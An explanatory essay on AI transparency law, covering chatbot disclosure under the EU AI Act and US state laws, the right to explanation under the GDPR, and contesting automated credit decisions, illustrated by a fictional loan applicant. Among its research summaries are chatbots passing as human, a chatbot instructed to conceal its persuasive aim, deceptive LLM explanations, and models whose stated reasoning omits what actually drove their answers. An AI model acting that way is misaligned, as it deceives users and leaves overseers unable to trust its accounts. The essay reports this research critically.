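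**A chat passes from machine to human.** Ana is transferred from the chatbot to an employee, and later the chatbot returns to confirm an appointment. When a service mixes the two, the Commission requires disclosure for the specific outputs that come from the AI. A permanent banner reading "You are chatting with an AI" would be false while the employee is typing, and with only a greeting at the top of the window, Ana would not know that the chatbot had returned. A label on each message solves both problems. Article 50 does not require the bank to tell Ana when she is talking to an employee, but she has good reason to want to know, because she might explain her repaid debt more fully to someone who can look into it.

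### How American states differ

Several US states have passed disclosure laws, most of them narrower than Article 50. The table is based on a law firm's comparison in Wiley Connect's *State Chatbot Laws Are Moving From Transparency to Risk Management*.

| State | When a company must disclose the AI | In effect |
|---|---|---|
| Utah (SB 226) | When a consumer clearly asks; without being asked in higher-risk dealings such as financial, health or legal services | May 2025 |
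| Maine | When a reasonable consumer could think a person is answering | September 2025 |
| California (SB 243) | When a user could mistake a companion chatbot for a person | January 2026 |
| Connecticut (SB 5) | Companion chatbots: at the start and every three hours, or every hour for minors | October 2026 |
| Washington (HB 2225) | Companion chatbots: at the start and every three hours, or every hour for minors | January 2027 |

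In the EU, a company must tell people they are dealing with an AI unless this is obvious. In Maine, it must do so only if people might be misled, and the law sets no time for the disclosure. Utah leaves the most to the consumer, who has to suspect they are dealing with an AI before asking. Ana's loan enquiry would probably fall under Utah's stricter rule for financial services, but a question about a parcel would not.

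The laws on companion chatbots apply to systems designed to sustain a relationship, and many exempt customer service. They can still have stronger enforcement provisions than Article 50. California lets people sue if a breach injures them, and Oregon's law, which takes effect in January 2027, sets damages of $1,000 per violation, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026).

### Whether people can tell without a notice

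These rules would do little if everyone recognised a machine immediately. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed testing whether a machine could pass for a person in conversation, and the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Ben Bergen ran such a test with nearly 500 people. According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, each judge chatted with a person and a language model at the same time on a split screen, and had five minutes, or fifteen in a replication, to decide which was the person.

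Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the actual human. They picked Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B 56% of the time. Both models had instructions to play a particular human character. Without those instructions, the figures dropped to 36% and 38%. ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, reached 23%.

The instructions matter for the law because they come from whoever runs the system. A company can use them to make its chatbot pass as a person, while an ordinary chatbot gives itself away more often. Even so, more than a third of judges chose GPT-4.5 as the human when it had no character to play. Those judges knew that one of their two partners was a machine, but customers get no such warning. GPT-4.5 is also an old model by now.

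People were somewhat better at identifying AI in group chats. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), people and AI agents talked together in short, unstructured discussions. The people usually identified the agents but mistook some for humans.

Spoken conversation was harder to fake, at least until recently. For *Human or Machine?* (2026), Li, Gao and colleagues had 28 volunteers record short conversations with nine voice systems, then collected 2,968 judgments from 397 listeners. Listeners took the systems for human in 7% to 31% of cases. For recordings of real people, the rate was 87% in English and 70% in Chinese, so listeners also mistook a fair number of humans for machines. The systems' answers made sense, so listeners identified them mostly by their regular intonation, lack of hesitations and mechanical manner. Listeners who knew AI well were right 78.8% of the time, and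 those who knew it least were right 64.2% of the time. The judgments end in September 2025 and do not cover newer voice systems.

A single written message gives readers the fewest clues about whether an AI wrote it. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with AI-written policy messages, some of them unlabelled. Of the people who read the unlabelled messages, 39% thought a human had written them, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure.

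A notice that people are dealing with an AI is most useful in an email, on the telephone, or in a chat with software told to act human. It may add almost nothing in an ordinary chat window.

### Sales and cooperation

Companies have long feared that disclosure would drive customers away. *Machines vs. Humans*, a 2019 field experiment by Luo and colleagues, randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to sales calls from a chatbot or a human worker. The undisclosed chatbot sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When customers learned before the conversation that the caller was a machine, purchases fell by more than 79.7%. These customers were curt and considered the same chatbot less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

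Luo and colleagues found that disclosing later in the call reduced the loss in sales. The EU no longer allows this, because Article 50(5) requires disclosure at the first interaction. The finding shows why timing matters, since a customer who learns that the caller is an AI only after becoming interested in the offer has already made part of the decision under a false belief.

*Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* (Xu, Dai and Yan, 2026) reports a newer field experiment, run with a Chinese freight platform, that found a much smaller effect. The platform's voice chatbot called 11,000 truck drivers with offers of work, and disclosing at the start of the call that it was a chatbot reduced the drivers' responses by about 11%. The two results do not establish a trend, since a driver looking for work has more reason to stay on the line than someone who receives a sales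 call.

Xu and colleagues also gave the chatbot humanlike interjections and filler words, which raised the response rate by more than 5.6% and improved results even when the chatbot had identified itself as a chatbot. Drivers also told the more humanlike chatbot more about themselves. A company can thus comply with Article 50 in its first sentence and then weaken the disclosure's effect during the rest of the call. The Commission treats humanlike features that may mislead as an inadequate form of disclosure, but it does not prohibit filler words after a clear notice.

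Laboratory games give a cleaner measure of trust because both sides have something to lose. In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (2019), Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues had 698 people play at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, two players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each can gain by defecting alone. Half of the participants played with a human and half with a bot. The researchers told about half of each group the truth about their partner and misled the rest.

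People cooperated in 46% of decisions with bots and 41% with humans. But they cooperated about ten percentage points less when they believed they were playing a bot, which cancelled the bots' advantage. They did not change this attitude as the bot kept cooperating. Telling another 190 participants that people are better off treating the bot like a human made no difference.

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues concluded from this that people might prefer not to know they are dealing with a machine if they gain from cooperating with it and would cooperate less once they knew. Nobody can consent to the deception case by case, because asking permission to pass as human reveals the secret. People would have to agree in advance to a policy that lets machines deceive them in certain settings. The researchers compared it to orchestras that audition musicians behind a screen so that the jury does not know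 their gender.

One weakness of the comparison is that the jury knows about the screen and uses it to control its own prejudice, whereas a customer deceived by a sales bot does not know that anything is hidden, and the seller keeps the profit. Such a policy may be justified where both sides clearly benefit, but the EU has not provided for it.

Telling people that they are dealing with an AI may also reduce cooperation less than it used to. *When Trust Collides* (2025) still found that people cooperated more with partners introduced as human than with partners introduced as AI. In *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), though, one exchange of messages before the game raised cooperation with an AI from 49% to 84%, and people who could communicate cooperated with it at least as much as with a human. They most often answered a human's moves in kind, while their most common strategy with the AI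 was to cooperate whatever it did. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), calling a teammate an AI made no significant difference to ratings of trust and fairness, and the group's behaviour predicted cooperation better than the label did. The bots of 2019 could not talk to their partners, which may explain part of the change.

### Persuasion

The European Commission's press release *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations* (2026) says the duties will reduce "the risk of deception and manipulation". There is better evidence that they reduce deception than that they reduce manipulation.

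Gallegos and colleagues gave 1,601 Americans a message, written by GPT-4o, in favour of one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. Some participants saw a label attributing the message to an expert AI model, others saw one attributing it to a human policy expert, and the rest saw no label. Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale, and the labels had no significant effect. The difference between the AI label and no label was 0.11 points, with a margin of error of just under two points. Among those who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it, so disbelief cannot explain the result. However, older participants reacted more negatively to the AI label than to the human one.

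Article 50(1) mainly concerns live conversations, which differ from written messages. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested notices in such conversations in the last week of July 2026, just before the article began to apply. They adapted the design of Hackenburg and colleagues and had 1,500 adults in the United Kingdom chat with a model that argued for a policy. They instructed the model to use facts and evidence and to hide its aim. Only the notice on the screen varied between participants.

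| Notice | Average shift towards the policy, on a scale of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 points |
| A card and a permanent banner identifying the AI | 13.1 points |
| The same, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

The AI notice made practically no difference. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr could rule out an effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction, and 97.8% of those who saw the notice remembered it. It probably had so little effect because participants didn't need it to recognize the chatbot. Between 98% and 99% of participants in every group knew that they had talked to one, and 29.5% of those who had seen no label falsely remembered seeing a label.

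Participants who read the chatbot's instructions argued back more, found the conversation more manipulative and wanted stronger penalties for the campaign behind it. The card showing these instructions included the aim, the method and the order to conceal the aim, so the experiment does not show which of these caused the effect. The effect may fade as people get used to such cards, and a company could misstate its aims unless someone checks. The experiment also used political topics on which people are fairly easy to persuade, so the figures may not apply to loans.

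The principle may still carry over. Ana probably wouldn't learn anything from a notice reading "I am an AI system". If it added "and my instructions are to recommend the bank's payment insurance", she would have a reason to check whether she needs the insurance. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point to the EU's 2024 regulation on political advertising, which requires advertisers to name their sponsor and, when they target people using personal data, to explain how. The Commission's demand that agents name the person they act for would reveal whose interests an agent serves, but not what it has been told to achieve.

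### Reminders for users of companion chatbots

New York, Connecticut and Washington require companion chatbots to repeat the notice every three hours in a long conversation, although New York requires it at most once a day. The Commission also expects companion chatbots to give reminders. The reminders are meant to make people less attached to a chatbot by keeping them aware that it cannot feel anything.

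Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo question whether people should be reminded that they are talking to a chatbot, in an opinion paper described in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. Several studies found that people in relationships with chatbots know they are not talking to a human and become attached anyway. Some confide in a chatbot because it is not human and will not judge them or gossip, and confiding strengthens attachment. Reminding a lonely person that their only source of support is not human may deepen the loneliness, and Laestadius and Campos-Castillo fear that in extreme cases it could contribute to suicidal thoughts.

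*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about the EU's rule and argues that disclosure may deepen a user's trust. It cites users of the companion app Replika who regard the chatbot as a friend while knowing that it is software. Some survey evidence links seeing an AI as non-human with confiding in it. For *Beyond Anthropomorphism*, Shibuya (2026) surveyed 2,400 people about what they had told generative AI. Those who saw the AI as distinctly non-human and also felt that it reasoned as they did had about eleven times the baseline group's odds of having confided something deeply personal. The survey cannot establish causation, and because this group held both beliefs, it does not isolate the effect of knowing that the AI is not human.

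UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) reports that another research team recommends reminders within the chat, partly because some users do not know that chatbots are not real. Both positions can be right about different users. A reminder informs someone who is confused, but it does not help someone who is lonely and already knows they are talking to an AI, and it may make them feel worse.

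Neither side can cite a trial that assigned users of companion chatbots to different reminders and followed them for months, and legislators chose the three-hour interval without one. Campos-Castillo and Laestadius want researchers to find out how reminders affect dependence and which wording works best (MSUToday, 2026). In the meantime, a notice at the start and an honest answer to anyone who asks seem well justified, since the objections concern repetition. A timed reminder that interrupts someone during a crisis is much harder to defend, and Laestadius suggests finding out when reminders should pause.

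### What disclosure achieves if behaviour barely changes

Whether people act differently is an incomplete test of the notices. Someone who reads a sound argument and learns that an AI wrote it may reasonably remain convinced, because the argument is as good as before. The result of Gallegos and colleagues is therefore compatible with people either using the label well or ignoring it. When people care whether they are dealing with an AI, as in a sales call, disclosure can change their behaviour a great deal.

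Informed autonomy requires that people know whether they are dealing with an AI. A notice can give them that knowledge, even if they then make the same choice. Ana may be content to ask a chatbot about repayment periods but prefer to discuss her divorce with a person, and she can only make that distinction if she knows which she is dealing with.

The duty also restrains companies, whether or not customers read the notice. If a bank gives its chatbot a human name and a photograph and lets customers believe it is an employee, the chatbot's supplier now risks a fine. Before the rule, an authority would have had to show that the pretence misled consumers in their economic decisions.

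Telling people that they are dealing with an AI does little to protect them from persuasion. If legislators rely on a notice for this, it may displace measures that work better, such as disclosing the system's aim or banning certain sales techniques. A company could also point to the notice when a customer complains of pressure. This would not be a legal defence under the EU AI Act, because complying with the transparency rules in Article 50 does not make a system's use lawful.

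For Ana, the scoring notice is probably more useful than the chatbot notice. She can usually guess that she is talking to a chatbot, but she cannot tell that a model scored her or that the loan officer saw its recommendation first. Unless she knows about the model, she has no reason to ask how it reached its result or whether it counted a debt she has repaid.

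## Understanding a system well enough to use it or dispute it

Once Ana knows that a model scored her, she can ask why her score was so low. An explanation is a usable account of how a system works or why it gave a particular result. Whether an account is usable depends on what its recipient has to do next.

A user needs to know what a system is for and where it fails. Before relying on the bank's chatbot, Ana would benefit from knowing that it can summarise the bank's published terms but cannot see her account, and that it sometimes miscalculates repayments. A description of its neural network would not help her.

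A person affected by an AI system's result needs to know why the system produced it. The AI Act requires documents about high-risk systems, but they go to someone other than the affected person. Osborne Clarke's marked-up text defines "instructions for use" as information that the provider gives the deployer about a system's purpose and proper use. In Ana's case, the bank is the deployer, and the instructions it receives contain no information about her.

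### Three kinds of explanation

A general explanation describes how a system behaves across all cases. For example, a bank might publish a page explaining that its model considers income, debts and late payments.

Feature attribution, a common technique for explaining a single result, divides a score among the inputs and shows how many points each one added or removed.

A counterfactual explanation also concerns one case, but describes a change in the inputs that would have led to a different result. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed such explanations in "Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box" (2018) to help people understand a decision, contest it, or learn what to change to get a better result next time. Nobody has to publish the model's inner workings, because software can run the model repeatedly on altered inputs until the result changes.

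Many changes would reverse a refusal, so Wachter and colleagues looked for the smallest. Their method searches for altered inputs x′ that minimise

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x stands for the person's actual inputs, f for the model and y′ for the score they need. The first term penalises missing that score, and λ sets how heavily. The second term, d, measures the distance between the altered inputs and the actual ones. One version of d adds up the changes after dividing each by how much that input typically varies between people. Otherwise, a 200-euro change in monthly income would count the same as a 200-euro change in debt.

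### Ana's score worked through

Suppose that the bank's model is a simple sum, and that it recommends refusal below 500 points.

| Input | Recorded for Ana | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | | +400 |
| Monthly income: one point for every 10 euros | 2,400 euros | +240 |
| Outstanding debts: minus one point for every 50 euros | 6,000 euros | −120 |
| Late payments in the last two years: minus 40 points each | 1 | −40 |
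| **Score** | | **480** |

Ana is 20 points short of 500. She would have reached it with 200 euros more income a month or 1,000 euros less debt. The late payment is in the past, so the bank's software leaves it out of the search.

To compare the other two changes, suppose that income typically varies by 500 euros between applicants and debts by 4,000. The change in income then has a size of 200/500, or 0.4, and the change in debts 1,000/4,000, or 0.25. The change in debts is smaller, so it gives the counterfactual. If Ana's recorded debts had been 5,000 euros instead of 6,000, and nothing else had changed, the model would have recommended approval.

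Feature attribution explains the same score differently, by comparing Ana with an average applicant. That applicant might earn 2,600 euros, owe 4,000 and have no late payments, for a score of 580 points. Ana scores 100 points less, with 20 points of the difference due to her income, 40 to her debts and 40 to her late payment. Both explanations are correct, although the counterfactual did not mention the late payment and feature attribution gives it as much weight as the debts.

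### What the counterfactual leaves out

Of the 6,000 euros on record, 2,500 belong to the old debt that Ana has repaid. With the correct figure of 3,500 euros, she would lose 70 points for debts instead of 120 and score 530, which is enough for the loan. The counterfactual still describes the model accurately, but she could take it as advice and use her savings to pay off another 1,000 euros when she only needs to have the record corrected.

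She has a chance of noticing the mistake because the explanation includes the recorded total. If the bank had only written that her debts were too high, she would probably have believed it. Leaving out inputs that a person cannot change, such as the late payment, has a similar drawback because they might also be wrong.

The counterfactual also doesn't show whether the rule itself is sound. Suppose the model measures income over the last three months, and Ana's clients often pay late. She learns that another 200 euros a month would have been enough, but not whether three months is a reasonable period for judging a freelancer. Someone would have to compare many applicants to find out whether the rule disadvantages freelancers in general.

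The bank also chooses which counterfactual to give Ana, and could pick one that draws attention away from an embarrassing input. Wachter and colleagues suggested offering several. None of them guarantees approval, because the bank may have retrained the model or raised the threshold by the time she has reduced her debts.

### Meaningful information under the GDPR

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision about them, and about the decision's significance and intended consequences. The controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process their data, must provide this information on request. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that this amounts to a right to have an individual decision explained, a point on which lawyers had long disagreed.

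A mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her not creditworthy. The agency told her it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that suggested very good credit standing, which made the refusal harder to understand. An Austrian court found in October 2019 that the agency had not given her enough of an explanation. The agency sent nothing more, but the authority enforcing the judgment decided that the agency had done its duty.

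CK sued again. The court in Vienna appointed an expert, who thought she should receive her data, the mathematical formula, the value she had been given for each factor and the intervals behind those values. To let her check this information, the expert thought, the agency would also have to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

The Court of Justice of the European Union took a different approach. It recognised "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and the result. The controller must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data, however complex the calculation. A complex formula or a description of every step does not satisfy the right, because neither is concise and intelligible. The court added that it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the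 result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. In CK's case, the agency also had to explain the difference between the good score it had sent her and the bad one that led to the refusal.

An explanation's purpose determines the standard it must meet. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable the person to "understand and challenge" the decision. A bank could therefore give Ana a simple, true counterfactual and still fall short if the counterfactual does not help her dispute the decision.

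The court treated checking whether the data are correct as a separate matter, covered by the general right of access to one's own data in the opening words of Article 15(1). Ana should therefore ask the bank for both an explanation of the score and a copy of the data behind it, because only the copy will reliably reveal the repaid debt.

### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that a trade secret excused it from telling CK more, and Austrian law generally denied access to information that would reveal one. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected such a blanket exclusion. A company that believes an explanation would expose a trade secret, or other people's data, must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person requesting it may see.

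This is a sensible compromise, because the company no longer decides whether its own excuse is valid. But it slows the process for someone who only wants to know why she was refused a phone contract.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied the ruling on 21 October 2026 in four cases against SCHUFA, the country's best-known credit bureau. *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) reports that SCHUFA had sent the claimants their stored data, the scores it had passed on and a risk rating for each type of data, such as past defaults or length of credit history. SCHUFA won all four appeals, and a court in Dresden must rehear the cases, as ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026) also reports. But the court's reasoning favours consumers on the main point. If a score really decided whether a company would deal with someone, SCHUFA must explain how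 it rated each type of data and how it weighed the ratings against each other, and it cannot refuse merely by calling the method a business secret.

Austria's highest administrative court, the VwGH (2026), also treats an automated decision as a precondition for the right. Following the Court of Justice's 2023 ruling on SCHUFA, a score qualifies if it plays a decisive role in someone else's decision. A person who only wants to check their score before applying for a loan may get much less. According to Rijo, the German judges doubted that the right even covers the "base score" that SCHUFA calculates only for consumers themselves.

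In the commentary *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* ("Transparency only when it hurts"), Hubrig (2026) warns against dismissing the judgments as outdated because SCHUFA is already replacing the scoring model in question. The complaint in the title seems fair, because someone who finds a mistake only after a refusal may already have lost the flat or the loan.

### The right to explanation in the AI Act

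Article 86 of the AI Act does not require a fully automated decision, so a loan officer's confirmation does not defeat it. In the current text, published on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page, a person has the right if these conditions are met:

- A deployer has taken a decision about them on the basis of output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III. Safety components of critical infrastructure, such as power grids, are excluded.
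- The decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way.
- They consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

The deployer must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Ana could learn, for instance, that the officer saw the score beside a recommendation to refuse and considered nothing else. EU or national law may restrict this right to an explanation. Article 86 also applies only where no other EU law provides the right, so Ana could not rely on it for an explanation the GDPR already gives her.

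It is uncertain when she can start relying on Article 86. The Act's general starting date has passed, and the postponement of the high-risk rules covers only the first three sections of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so read literally it already applies. But those three sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk, which apply to Annex III uses only from 2 December 2027, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* confirms. A bank can therefore argue that there is no high-risk system to explain yet. The wording does not settle the question, but anyone planning a complaint is probably safer assuming that Article 86 does not apply until then.

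A court in Sofia has asked the Court of Justice whether it can seek an interpretation of parts of the Act that do not yet apply, and how much explanation Article 86 requires. The dispute is between two insurers and depends on an expert report produced with software that the expert did not write. According to EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI*, which lists the case as pending, proprietary software becomes practically unusable in court if the expert must account for the entire algorithm, but otherwise the explanation may extend only as far as the software licence allows. The same Sofia court had already asked about automatically generated phone bills, according to EUR-Lex's *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025), although billing is not among the uses in Annex III.

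A less famous law may help Ana sooner. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) points to Article 18(8) of the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, whose rules apply from 20 November 2026. If a credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data, the consumer can demand a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. Ana would not have to show that the score was decisive, only that automated processing was involved. But she must be borrowing as a consumer, so the right would not apply if the 12,000 euros were for her translation business. Because this is a directive, she would rely on the national law that implements it.

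### Whether explanations help people spot errors

Designers often assume that people who see a system's reasons will catch its mistakes. Researchers have mostly tested this assumption on people who make decisions with a system's help, such as loan officers.

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues ran a series of experiments in which 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a model. The model's predictions were the same for everyone, but only some participants could see how it calculated them. People who saw a simple calculation were better at predicting the model's output. But those who could see the workings were worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

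In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) had participants judge the sentiment of beer and book reviews and answer questions from a law school admission test, with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The AI's help improved people's accuracy, but adding explanations did not improve it further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

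Later work found conditions under which explanations do help. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos and colleagues had 731 people solve mazes with a simulated AI over five studies. When the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's route easy to check, people followed wrong advice less often. Lee and Chew (2023) tested counterfactual explanations with seven therapists and ten laypeople who assessed the movements of stroke patients. These explanations reduced reliance on wrong outputs by 21% compared with explanations that highlighted important features, but the sample was small, so the result is preliminary.

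In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) ran a preregistered experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with a language model's help. People relied more on the model's answers when it explained them, whether the answers were correct or incorrect. They relied less on incorrect answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

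Explanations can also make false answers more convincing than the answers alone. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs About Misinformation More Often than Honest Explanations* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), 589 people each judged 20 news headlines. Misleading explanations strengthened belief in false headlines more than wrongly labeling them "true" without an explanation did. Participants found logically invalid explanations less credible, so they were not accepting just any text.

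*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) reviews earlier studies and offers a plausible reason for their mixed results: an explanation helps when it lets people verify the answer. People can use a source or a highlighted route through a maze to check an answer, but a reader shown which words in a review influenced the system's answer still has to judge the review.

On this account, Ana is better placed than the loan officer because she knows what she owes, while the officer sees debts of 6,000 euros and has no particular reason to doubt the figure. The discouraging experiments are therefore stronger evidence against using explanations to aid supervision than against giving them to affected people. But Ana can verify only facts about herself. She is in much the same position as the experiments' participants when judging whether the rule is fair.

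An explanation may also wrongly reassure people that a system is fair. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2024), Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl had people predict occupations from short biographies with the help of AI recommendations. When explanations highlighted words obviously linked to gender, participants overrode recommendations that matched gender stereotypes. When the highlighted words looked relevant to the job, participants tended to follow the AI even where it made stereotyped errors. A bank's model could similarly disadvantage a group through inputs that all sound reasonable.

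### When a language model explains itself

Ana may skip the legal routes and ask the chatbot why the bank refused her. It will probably give a fluent answer, for example that freelancers have irregular incomes. But the chatbot is separate from the scoring model. Unless the bank has connected it to the record of her score, it can only list common reasons for refusing loans.

The problem remains when a language model explains its own answer, because it generates the explanation the same way it generates any other text, piece by piece. Training rewards explanations that people find convincing or that accompany correct answers, but this doesn't guarantee that an explanation matches the model's computation. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The model used one pathway to estimate the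 sum and another to find the last digit. When asked how it had done this, it described carrying the one, as children learn to do in school.

The reasoning a model writes out before answering can omit what influenced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), also at Anthropic, gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, which indicates that the hint had influenced it, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

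Both models are old, and planted hints are an artificial test, so the percentages should not be applied to current products. Written reasoning can be useful evidence even if it is incomplete, but a reader cannot tell from the text alone whether it omits the deciding factor.

This also matters legally, because the Court of Justice requires an account of the procedure "actually applied". If a bank used a language model to assess loans and sent applicants the model's own account of its reasons, it could not be sure of meeting that standard. The bank would do better to test how changing an input affects the result, as one does for a counterfactual. For Ana's simple scoring model, the bank can store the calculation and have the chatbot explain it in plain words, with the figures alongside so that she can check the explanation.

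### Whether the right is worth having

The blog SmarterArticles argues that an explanation can be technically correct, legally defensible and almost useless to the person who receives it. It draws on several research papers from 2026. In one, the legal scholar Łukasz Górski calls technical explanations a "regulatory fiction". In another, three researchers in Germany show mathematically that the most popular explanation methods cannot reveal whether a decision was wrong.

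Ana's case supports this, because the attribution and the counterfactual both described the model perfectly but gave no sign that a debt was out of date. Exercising the right also takes persistence. More than five years after a judge first ruled in her favour, CK was still in court over a contract worth 10 euros a month. Janal (2026), in *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung*, describes a "principle of ineffectiveness" in German case law on SCHUFA, a play on the EU principle that national courts must make European rights effective.

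Consumer advocates reply that people need explanations to use their other rights. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by BEUC, the European umbrella group for consumer organisations, calls an explanation the minimum that people need to detect mistakes, identify unfair practices and seek redress. *Enlightenment 4.0*, a manual for businesses on the website of Austria's social ministry (Sozialministerium), similarly says that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court.

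The reply works well for factual errors. Once Ana sees the figure of 6,000 euros, she can tell that the decision is wrong without a method for detecting errors. The reply works less well for unfair rules. BEUC wants explanations to help people recognise breaches of the AI Act, including biased data or a lack of effective human oversight. But Article 86 covers only the system's role and the main elements of the decision, and a bank could explain both without revealing anything about its training data. A consumer organisation that collected explanations from hundreds of freelancers would have a better chance of finding a pattern.

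BEUC itself fears that the right will become a formality without official guidelines. It wants companies to explain significant decisions without being asked, and to give their reasons quickly if they think they owe no explanation. People who were still dissatisfied could complain to the market surveillance authority. The first proposal would probably help the most, since many people who get a refusal letter will never ask for an explanation. If Ana's letter listed the recorded debts, she could see the mistake on the day the letter arrived.

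## Challenging a decision made by or with an AI

Suppose the bank's letter does list Ana's debts, and she notices that they include 2,500 euros she has already repaid. She now knows the refusal is based on a mistake, but it still stands. To get it changed, she has to contest it, which means disputing a particular decision with someone who has the power to change it and must answer her objection.

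Several other steps resemble a challenge. If Ana complains about poor service, the bank may apologise without looking at the loan again. Article 16 of the GDPR entitles her to have the record corrected, which will help her next application, but does not oblige the bank to reconsider this one. If she gets an explanation, she learns how the model produced her score, but the score stays the same. An opt-out would have prevented the bank from using the model on her application, but it is useless once the bank has decided.

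### What a challenge needs

Ana can only challenge the refusal effectively if she has all of the following:

- **Notice.** She must learn that a model took part in the decision and that she may dispute it.
- **Reasons.** "Insufficient score" gives her nothing to answer, whereas "debts of 6,000 euros" does.
- **A way in.** Someone must accept her objection and her proof of repayment. A chatbot that sends her back to the application form does not.
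- **A reviewer with power.** The reviewer must be able to read the file, consider new evidence and override the score. It helps if this is not the officer who signed the refusal.
- **A deadline.** A correct decision after six months may come too late for whatever she needed the money for.
- **An answer.** The bank must respond to her actual objection, so that she can take the matter to an authority or a court if the response is poor.
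- **No penalty for asking.** The bank must not lower her score or close her account because she objected.

Companies can satisfy most of this list and still make a challenge pointless. For example, a reviewer who sees only the score that the first officer saw will repeat the mistake, even if the reply is prompt and polite.

### Legal and technical designs

In "The Right to Contest AI" (2021), the legal scholars Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban classify existing ways of disputing decisions by whether the law prescribes the steps in detail or states a general standard, and by whether it regulates only the procedure or also defines what makes a decision wrong. All four combinations already exist.

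| | Procedure only | Also defines what is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Detailed rules** | US copyright law: a platform removes a video after a notice and restores it after a counter-notice, unless the copyright holder sues | US credit card law: a cardholder disputes a listed type of billing error |
| **General standard** | GDPR, Article 22: a person may contest certain automated decisions | The EU "right to be forgotten": a search engine weighs privacy against the public's interest in a link |

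The detailed rules in the credit card law let a cardholder dispute a charge at little risk. The cardholder has 60 days to dispute it in writing, and the card company must settle the matter within two billing cycles and no more than 90 days. Until then, the company may not try to collect the disputed amount or report the cardholder as late in paying.

Article 22 gives Ana much less help. It grants a right to contest a decision but does not specify how a review should proceed or when a decision must change. The bank could hear her out, accept that the debt is gone and still refuse the loan, because lenders are generally free to choose their borrowers. Kaminski and Urban wanted the United States to have a right to contest AI decisions as well as rules on the systems themselves, and hoped lawmakers would design that right deliberately.

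"Contestable AI by Design" (2023), by Kars Alfrink and colleagues, reviews research on AI systems that people can dispute and identifies five design features: built-in safeguards, interactive control over decisions, explanations, a channel for requesting human review, and tools that let affected people or outsiders scrutinise the system. It also describes organisational practices, such as checking quality after deployment and submitting to outside oversight.

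In Ana's bank, interactive control could be a button that lets the reviewer correct an input and run the model again. When the reviewer corrects Ana's debts from 6,000 euros to 3,500, her score rises from 480 to 530 and the recommendation changes within seconds. This works only if the software has kept the original inputs and the version of the model.

The button would not help with her other objection, that three months of income is too short for judging a freelancer, because the model would apply the same three months again. To take that objection seriously, the reviewer needs permission to depart from the model and a way to report that its rule may be wrong.

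### GDPR Article 22

Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, traces European law on automated decisions to a French law of 1978, which barred courts from basing an assessment of someone's behaviour solely on automated processing. A 1995 EU directive extended the idea to other decisions, and the GDPR kept it as Article 22.

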